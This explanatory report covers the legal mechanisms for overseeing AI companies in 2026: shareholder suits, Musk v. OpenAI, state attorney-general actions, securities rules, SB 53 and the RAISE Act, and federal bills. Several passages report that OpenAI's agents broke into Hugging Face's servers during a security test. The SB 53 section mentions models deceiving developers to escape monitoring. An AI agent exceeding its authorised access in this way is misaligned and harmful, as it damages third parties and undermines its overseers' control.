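| Securities law | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), or investors | An important statement that was false or missing | Penalties or damages | Permits almost any structure that the company discloses |
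| Exchange rules on independence | The stock exchange | Too few independent directors | Removal from the exchange | Exempts controlled companies |
| State AI safety laws | The state's attorney general | A missing report, a false statement or a breach of the company's own framework | Fines | Small fines and narrow definitions |
| Export controls | The US Commerce Department | Very little in advance | Withdrawal of a model | Easy to abuse |

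### Suits by shareholders

A shareholder who thinks directors have breached their duties usually brings a derivative suit on the company's behalf. But the board normally decides whether the company should sue anyone, including its own members. In Delaware, a shareholder can bypass the board only by showing that at least half of its members could not judge the matter impartially.

The Delaware Supreme Court set out the current version of this test in a 2021 case against Mark Zuckerberg. Facebook had planned to issue non-voting shares so that Zuckerberg could give away much of his stock and keep control. It dropped the plan shortly before a shareholder challenge went to trial. The company had spent about $20 million on its defence, and it then paid about $69 million to the shareholders' lawyers. A pension fund sued to make the directors repay the money. The fund lost because it had not shown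 that enough of them were too close to Zuckerberg to decide fairly.

The most promising legal claim for AI safety is probably that directors failed to monitor one of the company's central risks. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a shareholder sued the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The board had no committee or regular process for hearing about food safety, and the Delaware Supreme Court let the case go ahead.

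The same argument could work against an AI company whose directors had no way of learning about dangerous models. It would be much weaker against OpenAI, which has a safety committee, even if the committee knew nothing about the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face. Directors have to make a good-faith effort to set up a monitoring system, but they can meet that duty even if the system is inadequate.

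At a public benefit corporation, shareholders who meet the ownership threshold (2% of the shares, or $2 million worth at a large listed company) can also sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance competing interests. OpenAI's commercial company is not listed, so at a valuation of $852 billion, its shareholders would together need about $17 billion of stock to sue. If it listed, they would need only $2 million, which would make the duty far easier to enforce.

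The OpenAI Foundation already owns enough stock to sue, but nine of its eleven directors also sit on the company's board and would have to decide whether to sue themselves. Even a successful suit would probably lead to a court order rather than damages, because Delaware does not treat a failure to balance competing interests as bad faith or disloyalty unless the company's charter says so. Directors could then hold another meeting, record better reasons and make the same decision.

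### Why the public cannot enforce a charity's mission

OpenAI's nonprofit exists to benefit all of humanity, but the law does not let just anyone sue if it stops pursuing that purpose. This limit is reasonable because if every beneficiary could sue, some would do so because OpenAI was releasing models too quickly and others because it was releasing them too slowly, and the charity would spend its money on legal fees.

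States therefore give the job mainly to their attorneys general. California also lets a charity's own directors, officers and members sue, along with anyone the attorney general permits to sue on the state's behalf ("relator status"). Donors usually give up control of their money unless they attach conditions to the gift.

California's attorney general denied Elon Musk's application for relator status, according to OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025). Musk sued as a donor instead. OpenAI's lawyers replied that he was no longer a "member, director, or officer" and so had no right to sue over how the charity used donations, according to NTD's *OpenAI Files for US IPO a Week After Competitor Anthropic*. Musk's side argued that California law protects people who give at a charity's request if the charity then misuses their gifts. The two sides were still disputing this on April 30,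 after the trial had begun, according to MLex's *Musk, OpenAI file trial briefs on key charitable trust dispute* (2026).

Members of the public can sue over their own injuries. For example, the family of a victim of the 2025 shooting at Florida State University sued OpenAI over the gunman's alleged use of ChatGPT to plan the attack. Such a suit could be expensive for OpenAI, but the family would be asking for compensation, not for a change in how the charity pursues its mission. People can also bring such suits only after someone has been harmed.

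Anthropic is a company, so attorneys general do not supervise its mission as they would a charity's. According to a 2023 article on the Harvard Law School forum, the agreement governing Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could be enforced by the company or by shareholders who had held a large enough stake for long enough. Anthropic's own leaders are therefore among the main people who can take the trustees to court.

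### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk sued in a California state court in February 2024 and moved to federal court that August. He mainly claimed that his donations had created a charitable trust (a legal duty to use the money for a particular public purpose) and that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had broken it by turning OpenAI into a commercial business. He also claimed that they had unjustly enriched themselves and that Microsoft had helped them break the trust. OpenAI's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) shows that he also accused the company of fraud.

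Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, reports that Musk wanted the $150 billion to go to a charitable trust and the court to unwind OpenAI's for-profit structure. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) puts the sum at up to $134 billion and adds that he sought the removal of Altman and Brockman. If he had won everything, the court would have removed Altman, which OpenAI's directors had failed to do in 2023.

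On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Goldman puts the deadline at three years. OpenAI had argued that any harm to Musk occurred before 2021, according to The American Bazaar. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). She also dismissed the claims against Microsoft.

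The jurors answered only the questions about timing and did not decide whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, whether Altman and Brockman had broken it, or whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission. Daily Journal's *OpenAI verdict leaves bigger AI questions unresolved* (2026) notes that a ruling on the last question could have been a landmark. Musk's defeat is therefore not a finding that OpenAI's restructuring was lawful. The attorneys general were not parties to the case, so the verdict does not prevent them from raising the same questions.

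Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. There was no reported ruling by early December 2026. The judge suggested that Musk would struggle to win the appeal, because when the deadline passed was a question of fact and the jury had "a substantial amount of evidence". Appeals courts rarely overturn findings of that kind. Even if he won, he would only get to argue the case itself, and he would probably again have to defend his right to sue.

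Deadlines for suing are useful because memories fade and companies need to know when old disputes are over, but they are poorly suited to charities, which tend to lose their missions gradually. A donor who sues at the first sign of commercial pressure may have too little evidence, but may run out of time while waiting for more. Musk had also asked for an order against OpenAI before its restructuring, arguing that the restructuring might never get approval from California and Delaware. The judge refused, according to a court filing by OpenAI (2026).

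Musk was also an unusual plaintiff because he ran a competing AI company, which gave him a commercial reason to want OpenAI's leaders gone, and because few other donors could have paid for such a case. The judge may well have been right to dismiss it. But the trial produced most of the public evidence about Altman's removal in 2023, which no regulator had done.

### What the attorneys general can enforce

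The attorneys general of California and Delaware do not face the same obstacles, because supervising charities is part of their job. California has a signed 2025 agreement with OpenAI that neither side can end alone, and disputes over it go to the San Francisco Superior Court. The agreement includes no fines, so a judge who found a breach would most likely order OpenAI to do what it had promised.

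The agreement also gives the state information that other outsiders lack. Senior managers of the company must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of the Foundation's strategy committee must be available twice a year. The state can also hire experts, at the Foundation's expense, to review any plan that requires advance notice, such as a change of control or a move of OpenAI's headquarters out of California.

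California approved OpenAI's restructuring on the condition that the company had provided accurate and complete information. If OpenAI had hidden something important, the state could try to reopen the restructuring, but a judge would probably hesitate to undo it after investors had bought shares in a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

An attorney general also has other interests, such as keeping a large employer in the state, which give some reason not to press a company too hard. The first term of California's agreement with OpenAI concerns keeping the company's headquarters in the state, and the agreement's introduction mentions jobs and tax revenue. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General, 2025) presents the promise to stay as one of the concessions Bonta secured.

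Few state lawyers know how to supervise an AI laboratory. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to help review the restructuring, according to Delaware News. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has been building an AI oversight programme in his office, according to The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (February 2026).

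### What they have done since 2025

California and Delaware have both subpoenaed OpenAI since the attack on Hugging Face. California Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation of the incident in August 2026 and served his subpoena on September 29, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Baker's *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (2026) reported Delaware's subpoena on November 2, a year after the state cleared OpenAI's restructuring.

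California sued OpenAI in mid-November. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. According to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026), the two main accusations are that OpenAI made deceptive claims about safety and that it created a public nuisance, the legal term for harming or endangering the community at large.

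California could bring either claim against an ordinary company that had never been a charity. The suit is therefore a useful precedent for Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX, but only indirect evidence that the 2025 terms work. Those terms require directors to put the mission first on safety. Proving a breach would require showing what the directors knew and why they acted, and the subpoenas may produce evidence of both.

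Other states can use consumer protection law even if they have no authority over OpenAI's nonprofit. Alabama opened an investigation in August, after joining several states in a letter to the company. The investigation is examining whether OpenAI's "inability or unwillingness" to make its products safe broke Alabama's law, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

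California sued about four months after OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents. That is fast for a government lawsuit, but the attack lasted only a weekend. Attorneys general can punish carelessness and so encourage companies to be more careful next time, though they cannot supervise an experiment while it is running.

The attorneys general may get some earlier warnings from the progress reports on its mission that OpenAI has agreed to publish at least once a year. The first was due around late October 2026. Not For Private Gain had asked OpenAI to explain in it how and when the safety committee learned of incidents, and had urged the attorneys general to notice what the report left out.

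### Securities disclosure and exchange rules

A company that sells shares to the public has to describe its business, its risks and who controls it. If the prospectus contains an important false statement or leaves out something important, the SEC and investors can each bring a case. Investors generally do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Someone who bought a share for $100 and saw it fall to $70 when the problem was revealed could recover up to $30, unless the company showed that something else caused the fall. Directors can also be liable if they did not investigate properly.

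These disclosure rules make it risky to hide a leader's power, but they do not limit that power. Anthropic told investors that their votes would generally not affect the outcome, and SpaceX's prospectus revealed how much of the vote Elon Musk would have. Both companies could then sell their shares. Disclosure mostly helps investors demand a lower price.

OpenAI has so far filed only a confidential draft of its listing documents. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic groups, wrote to the SEC about OpenAI's structure in 2026. Bracy, a member, argues that the SEC should pause the listing or set conditions on it until OpenAI fully discloses the risks of its governance. The coalition says no charity has taken a company it controls public before. The SEC, however, has proposed requiring less disclosure from companies that list at high valuations.

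The coalition has a good argument for disclosure, because investors would want to know that a committee shareholders don't elect could halt the company's best product. But the SEC protects investors, and full disclosure might leave the public worse off if it led investors to press for a weaker committee. The request also would not change who chooses OpenAI's directors.

Stock exchanges regulate boards more directly. Nasdaq and the New York Stock Exchange normally require listed companies to have a majority of independent directors and to have independent directors oversee executive pay and director nominations. Controlled companies may opt out of all three rules, but they still need an audit committee of independent directors. Anthropic uses the exemption to keep Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee.

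The exemption makes sense if the controlling shareholder is separate from the managers. A family that owns 60% of a company and employs an outside chief executive can protect itself by firing that executive. But at Meta and SpaceX the controlling shareholder is the chief executive, so the exemption removes a check on a chief executive who already needs little protection from the board.

California's terms would partly close this gap at OpenAI if the company listed its shares. They require a majority of independent directors, and committees on audit and risk, pay, and nominations made up only of independent directors. But the company's own board decides which directors count as independent.

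### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act regulate AI safety, but parts of them could also help a board supervise a chief executive. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

| Subject | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Published framework | Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it | Large developers must publish a similar plan |
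| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours of determining that an incident occurred |
| Whistleblowers | Protects staff who work on serious risks; requires an anonymous reporting channel | No comparable channel; New York's general whistleblower law applies |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, then $3 million |

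SB 53's reporting channel is its most useful provision for directors. At least once a quarter, a large developer must tell its officers and directors what staff have reported and how it responded. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company does not have to share it with that person. OpenAI's former directors had no such channel when they relied on two of Altman's subordinates for information.

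The protection might not have helped them much, though. It covers staff whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents, and their reports must concern catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. A complaint that the chief executive tells different people different things would usually not be covered.

The definition of an incident is narrow too. Under SB 53, a developer losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or is injured. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can count without an injury, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers during a security test without physically hurting anyone, so OpenAI could argue that it had nothing to report. The reporting deadline also runs from discovery, so it does little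 if the company is slow to notice an incident. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

Companies also write the frameworks that the law holds them to. Not For Private Gain found that the framework OpenAI wrote to comply with SB 53 applies mainly to models it deploys externally, while its older, voluntary framework also covers internal ones. The model mainly responsible for the attack was for internal research. A law that punishes companies for breaking their promises gives them some reason to promise less, although a very weak framework would attract criticism.

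The fines alone are too small to change much. Even the lowest estimate of what OpenAI spent on computing to investigate the attack is four times the maximum fine for one violation. Critics have alleged that OpenAI broke California's law when it released an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex. A finding against OpenAI would probably hurt its reputation far more than its finances.

### Three federal bills

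By December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three main proposals on advanced AI, none of which is law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares them. Each proposal would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block a dangerous model, so a chief executive would no longer always make the final decision on a release. The proposals differ in how much a chief executive could still decide alone.

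Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would let a company's leader choose when to apply for approval of an advanced model, but the company could not release the model until it was approved. The revised version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so leaders would keep more freedom to choose their own safeguards unless the regulator stepped in.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, making it harder for a leader to control what outsiders know. It would make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. It would also let the government require limits on how fast models' capabilities grow, giving it influence over what companies build as well as what they release. Most of these measures would take effect only after 18 months.

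### Abuse of government power

Officials can misuse the power to stop a model. A June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the best models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic returned them to the market on July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

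Four months earlier, Anthropic had resisted demands from the Department of Defense. The timing does not show that the order was a punishment, and the government may have had a real security concern, but companies cannot easily rule out retaliation when an agency can act first and explain little. California has to prove its claims against OpenAI to a judge, whereas US export-control law exempts most of the Commerce Department's decisions from the usual court review.

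The government can also influence companies through informal pressure. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. That refusal makes it hard to check whether officials treat companies alike. A stronger corporate structure would not solve this problem, as Goldblatt argues in an abstract posted on LexBlog.

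Government influence could entrench leaders as well as constrain them. If a chief executive gets on well with officials, directors may worry that the company would lose contracts or export licences if they replaced that person. Nvidia's directors cited input from senior officials when they reinstated Jensen Huang, but that input covered only whether his return posed a security risk.

These are strong reasons to limit how the government can use its power, but weaker reasons to leave the decision to company leaders, who face pressures of their own. A law could require the regulator to give written reasons, allow a quick appeal to a judge and make emergency orders expire unless a court extended them. A system like the MONITOR Act's would also need a deadline for the regulator's decisions, because a regulator that disliked a company could otherwise keep its model off the market by not answering.
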